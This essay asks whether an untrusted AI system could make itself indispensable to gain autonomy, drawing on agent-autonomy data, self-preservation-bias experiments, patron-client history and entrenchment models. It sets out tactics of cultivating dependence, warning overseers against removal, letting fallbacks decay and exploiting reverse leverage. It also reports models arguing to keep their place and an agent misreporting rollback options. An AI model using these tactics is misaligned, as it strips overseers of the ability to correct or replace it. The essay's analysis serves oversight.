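# Whether an Untrusted AI System Could Make Itself Indispensable to Win More Autonomy

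## What it means for an AI system to be indispensable to its overseers

An AI system is indispensable to its overseers when removing it would harm them so much that they keep it despite serious doubts about it. Suppose a company's online shop runs on software maintained by a coding agent, an AI system that writes, tests and installs code while people check some of the work. An engineer finds changes in the payment code that nobody asked for or can explain. The managers decide to switch the agent off until they know more, but then learn that the shop would stop within days without it. The agent has rewritten most of the program over two years, the engineers who knew the old version have left, and only the agent now makes the small daily repairs that keep orders moving. So the managers leave it running, and because the next repair is urgent, they also approve the wider access it has requested.

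This company is hypothetical, but its working habits are not unusual. Fortune (2026) reported in February 2026 that software engineers at major technology companies were saying they had stopped writing code themselves. In July 2025, according to Fortune (2025), an agent on Replit, a programming platform, deleted a user's database and then wrongly told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier copy, would not work. He recovered the data by hand and concluded that the agent had either made up its answer or not known the options. The account gives no evidence that the agent misled him on purpose, but he had to decide what to do next using information about the damage from the agent that had caused it.

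### Overseers, autonomy and replacement cost

An overseer is the person or organisation that can restrict, replace or switch off an AI system and decides how much it may do unsupervised. In the example, the overseers are the company's managers. A system is untrusted if its overseers cannot rule out that it pursues aims other than theirs, and misaligned if it does pursue aims they would reject. The managers' agent is untrusted, but they do not know whether it is misaligned, since the strange changes could be ordinary mistakes.

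Autonomy is how much a system may do without prior human approval. It covers the system's permissions, how long it works unsupervised and the resources it controls. An overseer's loss from replacing the system consists of the price of the substitute, the interruption to work and any lasting fall in performance.

A rough calculation shows how replacement cost bears on the decision. Say the managers put the probability that the agent is misaligned at *p*, expect a misaligned agent to cost them *L*, and would lose *R* by removing it. On expected cost alone, removal pays only when *pL* is greater than *R*, which is the same as saying that *p* must be greater than *R/L*. If *L* is $50 million and *R* is $1 million, a suspicion of just over 2% is enough to justify removal. If *R* is $10 million, the managers should keep the agent until their suspicion passes 20%. The agent's conduct could be identical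 in both cases. (The figures are made up, and real managers would struggle to put a number on any of the three.)

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep both legal authority over a system and physical access to it and still find intervention difficult because it has no workable alternative. It adds that independent fallback systems, people who have kept their expertise, and tested transition procedures make intervention easier. From here on, "fallback" means a tested way to keep essential work going without the system. Two companies could run the same agent, and it would be indispensable only to the one that had let its fallback lapse.

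### How overseers grant autonomy in stages

Overseers rarely give an AI system full autonomy all at once. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role, which changes from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. They treat the level as a design decision, separate from the agent's capabilities. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) makes the same distinction for organisations. An agent at its lowest level acts only when a person calls on it. People supervise the agent's multi-step work at the third level and can interrupt or reverse it, while the organisation delegates operational authority at the fifth. The paper forecasts that most real applications will stay within the first three levels.

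A stricter version is *Soei* (2026), a proposed scheme for recording what coding agents do and on what evidence. Its levels of autonomy range from only suggesting code to merging and deploying it unattended. Each level requires better evidence than the one below, and a fall in measured performance automatically demotes the agent, so it "earns and can lose" autonomy.

In practice, users decide less formally how much autonomy to give an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Newer users let it run without manual approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by their 750th session. The longest 0.1% of unsupervised runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Run times did not jump when new Claude models came out, which suggests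 that something besides better models contributed to the growth. Anthropic lists growing trust and more ambitious tasks among the possible causes. Fortune reported in March 2026 that some programmers let agents make more decisions partly because it saves time.

Fewer approvals do not always mean weaker oversight. In the same data, experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, so they seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The approvals they gave up may also have added little oversight. When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that an automated check would replace most permission prompts by default, it disclosed that users had been approving 97% of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers were each shown one plainly dangerous command.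 Only 13.6% of them stopped it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, but the 97% approval rate suggests that users were not reviewing the prompts carefully.

Each such step toward more autonomy resembles a further instalment of aid from a patron, a stronger state, to a client, the weaker government or force that acts partly on its behalf. A patron can insist on conditionality, giving the next instalment only after the client has met stated requirements, and *Soei*'s tests work this way. It can also offer an inducement, giving aid first in the hope of cooperation later. A user who clicks "don't ask again" because the prompts are tiresome is closer to offering an inducement, though with less thought. Anthropic's document on how it wants Claude to behave describes a conditional plan, in which "autonomy will be extended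 as infrastructure and research let us trust Claude".

The likeness goes beyond the schedule, because each instalment changes the conditions under which the overseer decides on the next. An agent with wider permissions does more of the work, so people do less of it and know less about it, and reducing the agent's role is harder than it would have been a stage earlier. The comparison has a limit, because the permission itself is easy to revoke. A Claude Code user can return to manual approval with a keystroke. The managers of the online shop could do the same, but they could not quickly make up for two years in which nobody else learned the code.

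### Three tactics

An AI system could in principle copy some of the ways clients have gained influence over their patrons. One is to become hard to replace, as a client does when it leaves its patron with no other partner. An AI system could do this by keeping the working knowledge of a program to itself.

An AI system can also discourage its overseers from removing it by warning that removal will cause failures. The warning may well be true, and the overseer often cannot check it without removing the system. Even after a failure, the cause can remain in dispute. Amazon held a meeting in March 2026 after a series of outages, at least one of which involved changes made with AI assistance, according to press reports cited by Fortune. Amazon responded that only one incident involved AI at all and that AI was not the cause. A manager will have a hard time judging a predicted outage if even the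 cause of a past one is disputed.

The last tactic is to exploit the overseer's reluctance to lose the system. The client (here, the AI system) asks for more or ignores a limit, and counts on the patron (the overseer) to give in rather than risk a break. Reverse leverage is the influence that a dependent client gains because its patron cannot do without it.

The tactics support one another, but a system would not need all of them. A warning that the overseer believes can make them reluctant to replace the system, even when a substitute is readily available. An overseer can also be reluctant without any warning if the system really would be hard or expensive to replace. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) predicts that AI agents that seek power will manipulate their overseers into giving them more freedom, and that agents that seek to preserve themselves will persuade overseers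 that an accessible off-switch is a needless liability. It gives no case to support this prediction.

### Usefulness, unplanned dependence and cultivated dependence

Overseers cannot tell from a high replacement cost alone how it arose. The agent in the online shop may be expensive to replace simply because it is very good. If the managers removed it, they would lose its good work, but they could carry on at some expense by hiring people or buying another agent. There is nothing wrong with this arrangement, and a slight suspicion of the agent would not be a good enough reason to end it.

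Dependence is a different condition, in which the overseer has lost the means of doing without the system, and it can grow with nobody intending it. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes how thousands of delegations, each of them reasonable, can add up to a state in which people have lost the skills to take decisions back and the systems have become "very costly and complex" to remove. That is the end point of a mathematical model and not an observation. Milder forms are already visible whenever a provider's service fails:

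- On 24 February 2026 an outage of Claude drew more than 4,700 error reports at its peak. Some developers compared the service to electricity and said they could not go on without it, according to NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"*. The 90% was a startup founder's joke.
- During another outage in March a senior developer at Meta turned to tasks that involved no coding. His skill had not disappeared, he said; using the model had just become easier even for the simplest things. Highload's *Вже не можу писати код вручну* ("I can no longer write code by hand") relays his account from Business Insider.
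- After the outage of 2 June the consultancy Thoughtworks listed what stops along with a model. In Thoughtworks' *Claude outage, June 2026* (2026) the list includes automated sorting of customer-support requests and data pipelines that rely on the model to interpret text.

These are mostly anecdotes, and the Meta developer could still work without the system, only more slowly. But they do show that people can come to rely heavily on a system within months, even when the system has no aim of its own. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found in February 2026 that many developers were unwilling to do even a limited number of tasks without AI help, according to a second-hand account in TBS Graduates' *The rise of AI-dependent developers could create a bigger problem*.

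A system cultivates dependence when it acts to make itself harder to remove than its work requires, because being harder to remove serves its ends. ("Ends" here means what the system's behaviour works towards, and implies nothing about consciousness.) *The Veto Variable* (2026) compares this with an earlier argument by Kulveit and colleagues that competition among many systems could leave people with authority in name only, without any system intending it. The paper argues that one agent acting on its own strategy could bring about the same result without competition. If both arguments hold, an overseer left with authority in name only cannot tell from that result alone which cause produced it.

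The essay *Can't we just unplug it?* likewise treats what makes an AI system hard to shut down as a separate question from motive. It compares AI systems that other things rely on with large banks and telecommunications networks, whose removal would damage things that people value and will fight to keep. It adds that developers competing for customers have reason to make their products hard to give up. A vendor can therefore cultivate dependence through a system that has no such aim itself. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) interviewed users who described AI companions that kept expressing needs and asking for reassurance, until some users felt obliged to look after them. This looks like cultivated dependence from the user's side, but the users' accounts cannot show whether it came from the product's design, its training or anything like an aim in the system.

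An overseer's response should depend on how the dependence arose. If it was unplanned, a fallback and some practice using it may be enough. A system that cultivates dependence could also undermine the fallback, for instance by letting the documentation needed to use it go out of date. Some designers would prefer to act before they know the cause. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) recommends building military systems from the outset so that one model can replace another, to keep "dependence from maturing into decision capture".

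### Keeping a place and gaining more freedom

A system that avoids removal does not necessarily gain any freedom. The managers of the online shop could keep their agent but cut its permissions and have an engineer read every change before it takes effect. That would be slow and expensive, but the shop could still fill orders. The agent gains freedom only if the managers' reluctance to lose it also makes them reluctant to restrict it, which does not happen automatically.

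Writers on AI risk often mention keeping power and gaining more of it together. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) discusses systems that would "gain and maintain power in unintended ways", while 80,000 Hours' *Early warning signs that AI systems might seek power* lists resistance to shutdown and the search for more resources as separate signs. The distinction matters because the experiments most directly relevant to these tactics test only whether a model argues for keeping its place.

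The largest of them is *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026), which tested 23 language models on 1,000 scenarios. In each scenario, a company must choose between its current AI system and a candidate whose test scores are, on average, up to five percentage points better. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the current system and once as the candidate. The researchers counted how often a model, given the same scores, recommended keeping the current system when playing that system but replacing it when playing the candidate. Thirteen models did this in more than 40% of scenarios. They cited switching costs and operational risks that appeared nowhere in the scenario when playing the current system, but dismissed the same costs as negligible when playing the candidate. Six models still showed the pattern in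 a variant where the current system was a known security risk.

That is close to the second tactic, a warning about removal that serves the one who gives it. But a model that argues for whatever role it receives would also score high. The researchers' neutral control is some evidence against this explanation, because the verdicts that the highest-scoring models gave as the candidate matched those of a disinterested judge, while the verdicts they gave as the system in use did not. The researchers add that their measure captures choices, not motives. A low score does not prove good judgement either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score, at 3.5%, yet in a test with real product names it agreed to be replaced by nearly any challenger, including models with worse published results.

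Researchers can also produce such arguments on purpose. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained to treat their own continued operation as worth preserving. When faced with replacement, these models cited lost context and unfinished work in conversations unlike their training examples. This shows that the behaviour can carry over to new situations once trained in, but not how often it would arise unprompted.

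Less direct evidence comes from the history of client governments, economic models of managers who make themselves expensive to dismiss, and organisations that have come to depend on an AI supplier, such as the Pentagon with Claude. Each is relevant to some of the steps. No documented case is known in which an AI system made its own removal disruptive, warned its overseers against removing it, and gained wider permissions as a result.

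## How client governments gained leverage over their patrons

American officers in South Vietnam found that the client government often did not do what the United States asked, even though it depended on American money and weapons. In 1963 Colonel Bryce Denno, senior adviser to one of the South Vietnamese army's corps, reported that finding ways to increase American leverage was "the single most important problem facing us there". Defense One (2014) recalled his report at a time when American officers were still writing manuals that contained little about leverage.

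Client governments had good reasons to resist American advice. Washington usually told them to defeat an armed rebellion by ending patronage, reforming the economy and making the army command professional. A government that held power through patronage and loyal generals could lose office by taking this advice, as the political scientist Walter Ladwig argues in his book on American aid to three such governments. Fair (2019), in *The forgotten front*, a review of that book, notes that regimes seem to have been most stubborn when they depended completely on American aid, probably because American behaviour had led them to believe that they were too important to fail.

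Colonial powers seldom had this problem because the British and French were themselves the government in their colonies, as Ladwig explained in a 2016 interview with Good Authority about his research (*The U.S. needs a new approach to counterinsurgency*). After decolonisation, even a weak government was legally sovereign. The political scientist Barbara Elias treats that legal status as a source of political opportunity for clients in the introduction to *Why Allies Rebel* (2020), the largest study of such partnerships discussed here. An AI system has no comparable legal standing, so any leverage it gained would have to come from tasks its overseers could not do without it.

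### South Vietnam, where the patron saw no substitute

Ngo Dinh Diem governed South Vietnam from the mid-1950s until 1963. The United States wanted a non-communist government in Saigon that could survive, and for most of those years US officials saw nobody better able to lead one. They gave Diem aid and public support and hoped he would carry out reforms in return.

Late in 1961 the Kennedy administration tried to strike a firmer bargain with Diem, offering many more advisers and much more equipment in return for a broader government and a share in his decisions. Diem objected that his country did not want to be a protectorate. Within weeks Washington settled for a promise of close consultation, and it still sent advisers in growing numbers.

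Ladwig told Good Authority that the American ambassador and others had pushed for conditions on aid, without much success, and that the policy of giving first "led to nought". According to *The Forgotten Front* (Byers, 2018), another review of Ladwig's book, the United States made aid to Diem conditional only twice. It appeared to gain influence when it did, but did not keep up the pressure.

Diem had leverage over the United States only as long as American officials preferred him to the alternatives. In 1963, after his government violently suppressed Buddhist protests, they let a group of South Vietnamese generals know that the United States would not try to stop a coup. The generals overthrew and killed him that November. A series of short-lived governments followed, so American officials had had reason to fear that there was no good substitute. As in the online shop's calculation, they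 still expected replacing Diem to do some harm, but they had come to expect more harm from keeping him.

### El Salvador, where the patron feared a collapse

El Salvador's government influenced Washington through its weakness. Revolutionaries took power in nearby Nicaragua in 1979, and by the end of that year El Salvador looked likely to be next. Reform-minded officers overthrew the government to prevent a revolution and set up a civilian-led junta, but another faction soon took control of the army. The war that followed, against the guerrillas of the Farabundo Martí National Liberation Front (FMLN), lasted 12 years and killed 75,000 people. American officials could see that a cut in aid might bring the government down, so Salvadoran leaders hardly needed to warn them.

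American policy then changed direction several times, and Ladwig's account in Good Authority makes it possible to follow what the client did after each change:

- **1979 to early 1981.** President Carter's administration tied aid to reform and pressed for elections. Ladwig judges this fairly successful.
- **1981 to 1983.** President Reagan's administration also wanted reform, but it thought that a patron should persuade its allies and not threaten them. It gave aid to build up the government's confidence. By 1983 it had to accept that this was not working.
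- **December 1983 to 1984.** Vice President George H. W. Bush flew to San Salvador with a secret ultimatum, listing reforms that had to happen if aid was to continue. A period of political reform followed, and in 1984 Salvadorans elected José Napoleón Duarte president.
- **The mid-1980s to 1989.** Pleased with the election, the White House and Congress mostly dropped their conditions. Reform stopped and political violence increased again.
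- **1989 to 1992.** Bush, now president, made aid conditional on talks with the guerrillas and on the prosecution of those who had murdered six Jesuit priests, their housekeeper and her daughter in 1989. The government complied to a relatively high degree, and the war ended in a settlement.

From 1981 to 1983, the United States also kept paying El Salvador because it was afraid to stop. Congress had passed a law that let Reagan send aid only if he certified every six months that El Salvador was making progress on human rights, and he certified it each time. Ladwig says the administration continually subverted the conditions to keep the money flowing, and he compares this with the Obama administration's later use of national-security grounds to avoid suspending aid to Pakistan. The Salvadoran army could see that the White House would not enforce the requirement.

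Yet the Salvadoran government gave way when Bush delivered his ultimatum in December 1983. It was still weak, and Washington still did not want it to fall, but the Salvadorans now believed the aid might stop. They were desperate for it, so the United States had probably had more leverage in the two preceding years than it had dared to use. The government's reverse leverage depended partly on how much Washington thought it could risk.

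### Ladwig's comparison of conditions and inducements

Ladwig's book covers the Philippines from 1947 to 1953, South Vietnam from 1957 to 1963 and, in the chapter *The Lesser of Two Evils* (2017), El Salvador from 1979 to 1992. In the archives, he found 26 "influence events", occasions when the client first opposed an American demand and the United States then tried to change its mind. He classed the American approach to each as conditionality (the client must act before the aid comes) or inducement (the aid comes first), and recorded what the client did.

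According to Byers's summary, clients almost always complied when the United States attached conditions and never when it relied on inducements. The Philippine case counts especially against the view that a valuable client must get its way. The islands were a former American possession of great strategic importance, and their government faced a communist-led rebellion by the Hukbalahap, or Huks. The United States nevertheless tied its aid to reform throughout, and the government carried out the reforms.

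Ladwig argues that gifts do not make a client feel obliged to return the favour, and that public praise makes later threats hard to believe. A president who has said on television that a government's survival is a vital national interest will struggle to convince that government that he is about to cut off its aid. Ladwig recommends that a patron setting conditions ask for results it can measure, set clear deadlines, and make the client believe it will carry out the threat. *Influencing Clients in Counterinsurgency* (Ladwig, 2016), an article on El Salvador alone, also concludes that strict conditions were crucial to gaining compliance.

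How much can three countries prove? In the Philippines the United States never tried inducement, and in South Vietnam it tried little else. A comparison between those two is also a comparison between two governments, two wars and two decades, any of which could account for the difference. Only in El Salvador did American policy switch back and forth often enough to separate the approach from the country, which makes it the best test of the argument. Even there the evidence is thinner than the summary suggests. Ucko (2017), in *Article Review 69*, a review of the article, observes that only three of its 16 Salvadoran episodes are examples of inducement. (He expects that a larger sample would have shown the same thing.)

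Ucko has more doubts about what counts as compliance. American officials often disagreed among themselves about whether El Salvador had done what they asked, and Salvadorans disagreed about how much would be enough. The client also consisted of several actors. For much of the war the army resisted or undermined its own government, so the president might accept an American demand that his generals then ignored. In the last years of the war, the United States made military aid conditional while economic aid continued regardless, and Ucko asks how anyone could code that as one approach or the other.

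A patron that fails to carry out one threat also weakens its later ones. In 1991, after guerrillas in El Salvador shot down an American helicopter, the United States restored military aid it had withheld from the government, intending this as a signal to the guerrillas. The Salvadoran army treated the aid as permission and launched an offensive severe enough to endanger the peace talks.

The United States also kept 55 military advisers in El Salvador. *Advising War* (Chinchilla, 2021), which draws on archives and interviews with advisers, argues that the advisers' personal relationships with Salvadoran officers were a channel of influence separate from aid. A coding scheme with only two categories would miss this channel.

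The timing of the conditions is a further difficulty. Ucko notes that the first Bush administration was far more willing than Reagan's to press El Salvador towards a settlement, mainly because the Cold War was ending. So conditions may have worked after 1989 partly because Washington had less to lose by enforcing them. In that case, its leverage came from needing its client less, and the conditions were only the means of using that leverage. The ultimatum of 1983 does not fit this explanation, because Washington still feared a communist victory. But it is a single episode, and archives are an imprecise record of how much a stronger patron feared.

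Fair objects to the choice of cases. Ladwig says he picked these three because he considers them the most significant American efforts of their kind in the Cold War, but he does not list the wider set he chose from. Readers therefore cannot tell whether he left out clients that defied strict conditions or clients that cooperated without any.

### Elias's count of 460 requests

Elias studied many more cases than Ladwig, who began with disputes and compared the ways the United States tried to win them. Elias's dissertation, *The Critical Ally*, draws on thousands of primary documents from five wars to identify 460 separate requests that foreign powers made of their local allies, including requests that both sides liked, and records what became of each.

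The American war in Afghanistan accounts for 148 of the requests, made between 2001 and 2011. *The USA in Afghanistan* (2020), her chapter on that war, includes requests to fight corruption, act against the drug trade and help with development programmes. Another 106 come from Iraq between 2004 and 2010. *The USA in Vietnam* (2020) covers 105 requests from 1964 to 1973, starting just after Diem's death. The Soviet Union made 21 in Afghanistan between 1978 and 1980, and the remaining 80 come from India's intervention in Sri Lanka in the late 1980s.

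Local allies complied with roughly a third of their patrons' requests, partly complied with another third, and did not carry out the rest. The proportions were similar from war to war. The communist government in Kabul complied with Soviet requests at about the same rate as the Afghan government complied with American requests decades later, although the two patrons had little else in common.

To check the pattern against a wider range of wars, Elias added four interventions by smaller powers: Egypt in Yemen, Syria in Lebanon, Cuba in Angola and Vietnam in Cambodia. She relied on secondary sources for these and compared them without coding individual requests. *Why Allies Rebel*, a review of the book in International Affairs Review, says that including them guards against selection bias. However, in all nine wars the intervening power lost at least a thousand of its own soldiers, as Elias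 explained to Porter (2019) in *Coercing an Ally*. That rule favours patrons that stayed despite heavy losses. A patron that dropped a difficult client early would probably not appear in the book.

The unfulfilled third also includes requests that local governments were too weak to carry out, so it isn't the share that clients defeated through leverage. Elias (2020), in *Why Local Allies Defy or Comply with Requests from Intervening Allies*, includes the ally's capacity among her four main explanations. The split into thirds counts a minor administrative request the same as a demand to share power. Refusing a request is also different from gaining something new, such as more aid or more freedom to act. Elias argues that allies with an indispensable role can extract concessions, but her 460 cases measure how often patrons got what they asked for.

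### When a patron could do the job itself

Elias found that whether a client complies with a patron's request depends partly on whether it shares the patron's aim, but also on whether the patron could carry out the request without it. For example, a foreign army can build a road on its own, but it needs the local government to pass a law.

Suppose a patron and its client government both want a road. If the patron's army can build it alone, the government has a strong incentive to let it, which economists call free-riding. Now suppose the patron wants to arm a village militia that the government distrusts. If the patron can go ahead alone, the government does better to take part, because it then keeps some control over the militia. If the patron needs the government's signature, the government can block the plan by refusing to sign.

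| | The patron could do the job alone | The patron needs the client to do it |
|---|---|---|
| **Their interests agree** | The client tends to leave the work to the patron | The client has reason to do it, since nobody else will |
| **Their interests conflict** | The client tends to take part, so that the patron does not act without it | The client can refuse |

The lower half of the table describes leverage. Spatafora, reviewing the book, calls a conflict of interests in which the patron could act alone "the only scenario in which the sponsor has significant leverage". If the patron needs the client, the client can block a demand by refusing it, unless the patron is willing to give something up to get what it wants. The patron can therefore recover its leverage over a particular demand by becoming able to do that one job itself, without replacing the whole government.

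When a patron can do everything itself, clients who agree with it stop contributing. This part of the theory may be less general than the rest. Elias reports a pattern of free-riding in Afghanistan that she did not observe in the other wars, though in a later essay she describes free-riding by allies with shared interests as common in such partnerships.

An acute threat from the enemy could also make a client more compliant, because a government that feels safe can more easily refuse its patron. Saigon's compliance with American requests rose sharply after communist forces attacked cities across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive of early 1968.

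The Soviet Union took acting alone to its limit in Afghanistan. In 1980, after invading the country, it stopped asking the Afghan government for reforms and placed its own agents inside the regime to carry them out, as Elias describes in *The USSR in Afghanistan* (2020). It no longer needed Afghan consent, but it now had to run a state in the middle of a war, and its troops did not leave until 1989.

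These bargains are why Elias avoids the term "proxy war". In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Local Partners Are Not Proxies*, she argues that "proxy" implies a subordinate the patron can steer by giving or withholding resources. The term leaves out what the patron needs from the client, such as local knowledge, legitimacy and someone to hand over to eventually. The harder the client is to replace, she writes, the less credible a threat to withhold aid is. Her objection applies to Ladwig's advice too, since conditions on aid work only if the client believes the patron will enforce them.

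### Evading a demand without refusing it

Some clients avoid answering their patron's demands, which neither Ladwig's comparison nor Elias's is designed to explain. Kim (2025), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, treats this as a separate strategy, which he calls demand evasion. A client evades a demand when its patron repeatedly raises a strategic issue and the client avoids answering without provoking punishment. Most earlier research asked why clients accept or reject demands.

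Evasion suits a client when compliance would hurt it at home and an open refusal would give the patron a clear occasion to retaliate. While the matter stays open, the patron's officials can keep hoping the client will comply and do not have to decide whether to carry out a threat. Vague conditions make evasion easier. Ladwig complains that the terms Congress attached to aid for Pakistan in 2011 were so broad that one could always claim progress. His insistence on measurable results and deadlines is partly a remedy for evasion, because once a deadline passes without action, the patron has to treat silence as a refusal.

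The patron may still choose to let the date pass. *The Risks and Rewards of Arms and Influence* (2026), a dissertation on what clients do when a patron stops supplying weapons, observes that patrons hesitate to stop because they expect the client to find another supplier. Its case studies of Iraq and Pakistan suggest that the client's response depends on whether another supplier exists and whether the client thinks the patron is truly committed to its security. The client may give in, bargain, endure the loss or diversify its suppliers. Diem had leverage because his patron had no alternative to him, but here the client's leverage comes from being able to turn to other suppliers.

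### Whether compliance helped patrons win

Ladwig and Elias disagree about how much a client's obedience matters. In Byers's reading of Ladwig, American influence largely determined how the three wars ended. The United States had the most influence in the Philippines, where the government won, and could never bring about reform in South Vietnam under Diem, where American policy failed. In El Salvador, both American influence and the outcome fell between those two cases.

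Elias (2020) found little connection between whether clients followed their patrons' advice and whether they succeeded in the nine wars she studied. In *Conclusion*, the final chapter of her book, she gives two reasons. The intervening powers did not always offer good advice, so following it did not always help. And stronger allies, such as Sri Lanka, were better at both fighting insurgents and resisting their patrons, so a client could defy its patron and still succeed.

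Her sample is larger, and other work gives reason to doubt that reform won the Philippine war. Hazelton (2021), in *Bullets Not Ballots*, examines that war and several other supposed successes of good governance, and argues that governments won by using force against civilians and making deals with rival elites. If she is right, the Philippine government's obedience to Washington may not be why it won.

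Complying with a patron's conditions could even do damage. In 1984 the American aid agency USAID used conditions to push El Salvador into unpopular austerity measures. Ucko accepts that this was a success for conditionality, but the measures led thousands of people to protest, and the economy grew by only 1% between 1984 and 1989. He suspects that local leaders sometimes refused their patron's demands because they knew better what their country would tolerate.

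Fair raises the same possibility about the gravest warning a client can give, that reform would make its regime collapse. Ladwig never considers in detail what would have happened if the resisting governments had carried out the reforms, and Fair asks whether those governments might have been right.

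## Why being costly to replace buys freedom of action

A patron may have good reason to keep a client it distrusts if losing the client would be worse for it than keeping the client, and the client can take advantage of this. Two formal models describe ways an agent might do so. In a 1989 model, managers spend a firm's money on projects that they run better than anyone else could. In a 2019 model, an agent leaves a problem unsolved because the payments would stop once the problem was gone. Neither model is about AI, so how well they apply to an AI system depends on which of their assumptions it would meet.

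### The keep-or-replace rule

The online shop's calculation works for any overseer. The highest suspicion *p* an overseer will tolerate is *R/L*, the replacement cost divided by the loss from a harmful system. A payments company that could lose $200 million through a harmful system would tolerate a suspicion of up to 2.5% if replacing the system cost $5 million, and up to 15% if it cost $30 million.

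Now suppose the company's suspicion is 10%, which makes the expected harm $20 million. It would replace the cheap system but keep the expensive one, which saves it $10 million compared with replacement. It could therefore accept up to $10 million of further expected harm, perhaps by letting the system move customers' money unsupervised, and still prefer to keep it. That margin, *R* − *pL*, limits how much freedom the system can gain from its replacement cost. The system may gain much less, since the company can also refuse the request and keep the system as it is.

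Doctors use a similar rule when they decide whether to treat a patient who may or may not be ill. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one the doctor withholds treatment, above the higher one the doctor treats at once, and between them the doctor orders a test. An overseer can investigate before deciding too. (The usual medical formula also counts the harm of treatment only for patients who turn out to be healthy. If the company regretted paying *R* only when the system turned out to be harmless, its threshold would be *R*/(*L* + *R*), or 13% instead of 15%.)

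Investigating is worthwhile only if the result can change the overseer's mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean test, one in which the model does no harm, should reassure an overseer. If the overseer wants to know whether a model does harm once in 1,000 prompts or half as often, a clean test of 520 prompts lowers the odds of the higher rate only to 0.77 times their previous value. A 15% suspicion would fall to about 12%. If the rates were one in 100 and one in 200, the same result would lower it from 15% to just over 1%. So for rare misconduct, ordinary testing barely changes *p*, and the decision depends mostly on *R* and *L*. Kaur adds that a test that sharply separates safe from unsafe models needs far fewer trials, but that models can deliberately underperform in tests they detect.

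The rule assumes that the overseer can absorb *L* and make it up later, which is wrong if the harm would bankrupt the company or leave nobody able to remove the system. Tolerating a 15% chance of such an irreversible loss because replacement is expensive would be reckless.

The rule also treats the replacement cost, *R*, as fixed. Suppose the company's suspicion is 2% this year, when replacement costs $5 million, and 10% next year, when replacement costs $30 million. Under the rule, the company keeps the system both times, even though 10% suspicion would have been more than enough to justify removing it at the earlier price. A more careful overseer would count the expected rise in *R* as a cost of waiting.

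### Managers who invest in themselves with the firm's money

The agent can cause that rise itself. In their 1989 paper *Management Entrenchment*, the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny describe managers who make specific investments, spending that is worth more under the present manager than under any substitute. Their simplest example is a secretary who designs a filing system that nobody else can understand. Similarly, a plant manager can always have a project under way that only he can finish. A chief executive who is the best person available to run a railroad may spend its spare cash on upgrading the line when a dividend would be better for shareholders.

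In the model, the incumbent manager has ability *a* and invests an amount *I* at a cost of *c* per unit. The firm's value before it pays him is

*V* = *aB*(*I*) − *cI*

where *B*(*I*) is the profit per unit of ability. It rises with investment, but by less and less. A substitute with ability *s* would inherit the investment and could add a further amount *J*, which would make the firm's value

*W* = *sB*(*I* + *J*) − *c*(*I* + *J*)

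The result depends on two assumptions. The substitute cannot undo the investment, so *J* cannot be negative, and the incumbent is better at this line of business, so *a* is greater than *s*. The substitute would want to invest less than the incumbent already has, so he adds nothing. The cost of the existing investment is the same whoever is in charge, so the gap between the two values is (*a* − *s*)*B*(*I*), which grows with every unit the incumbent invests.

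The manager then negotiates with the board of directors. His reward is a function *f* of the gap. It rises with the gap, though by less than the full amount, and falls to zero if the substitute would do better by more than a lenient board will overlook. Shleifer and Vishny define this reward broadly, to include salary as well as company aircraft and pet projects that the board knows are wasteful. They stress that a manager who is costly to replace wins more latitude in running the firm. The board can have the same reason to grant pay or latitude, since it would lose the gap if it refused and he left.

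A manager who owns a fraction *b* of the firm gives weight *b* to its value and 1 − *b* to his reward. He stops investing when the loss on his shares exactly offsets the gain in his reward:

*b*[*aB*′(*I*) − *c*] + (1 − *b*)*f*′(*a* − *s*)*B*′(*I*) = 0

(The primes mean the effect of one more unit.) At the level of investment that is best for the firm, the first bracket is zero but the second term is still positive, so the manager invests more than that.

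A made-up example illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose the incumbent's ability is 10 and the substitute's is 8, *B*(*I*) = 2√*I*, each unit of *I* costs 1, and the manager's reward is half the gap.

| Manager's weight on the firm's value | Investment | Firm's value under him | Firm's value under the substitute | Gap | His reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best for the firm) | 100 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
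| 0.5 | 121 | 99 | 55 | 44 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 361 | 19 | −57 | 76 | 38 |

The manager in the bottom row has destroyed 81 of the firm's 100 in value to raise his own reward by 18. After paying him, the firm is worth −19, so the board has good reason to regret hiring him. The board still should not fire him, because the firm would be worth −57 under the substitute. The substitute would have been worth 64 to the firm if he had been in charge from the beginning, but the board can no longer choose that.

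In the paper, the weight *b* is simply share ownership, but it could also be interpreted as how closely an AI system's aims match its overseer's. Under that interpretation, the middle row is more troubling for detection, because a half-aligned system reduces the value to its overseer by only 1%, which few overseers would notice, and still widens the gap by 10%. A system that gave almost no weight to its overseer's interests would do so much damage that somebody probably would notice. Shleifer and Vishny expect the board or a hostile buyer to step in eventually when profits fall too low.

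The board in this model may be competent and honest, but it approves the investment because it cannot judge it well in advance. Later, it may know only that the firm depends on the manager. Even a good investment can leave the owners worse off if it gives the manager enough bargaining power, because he cannot commit beforehand not to use it.

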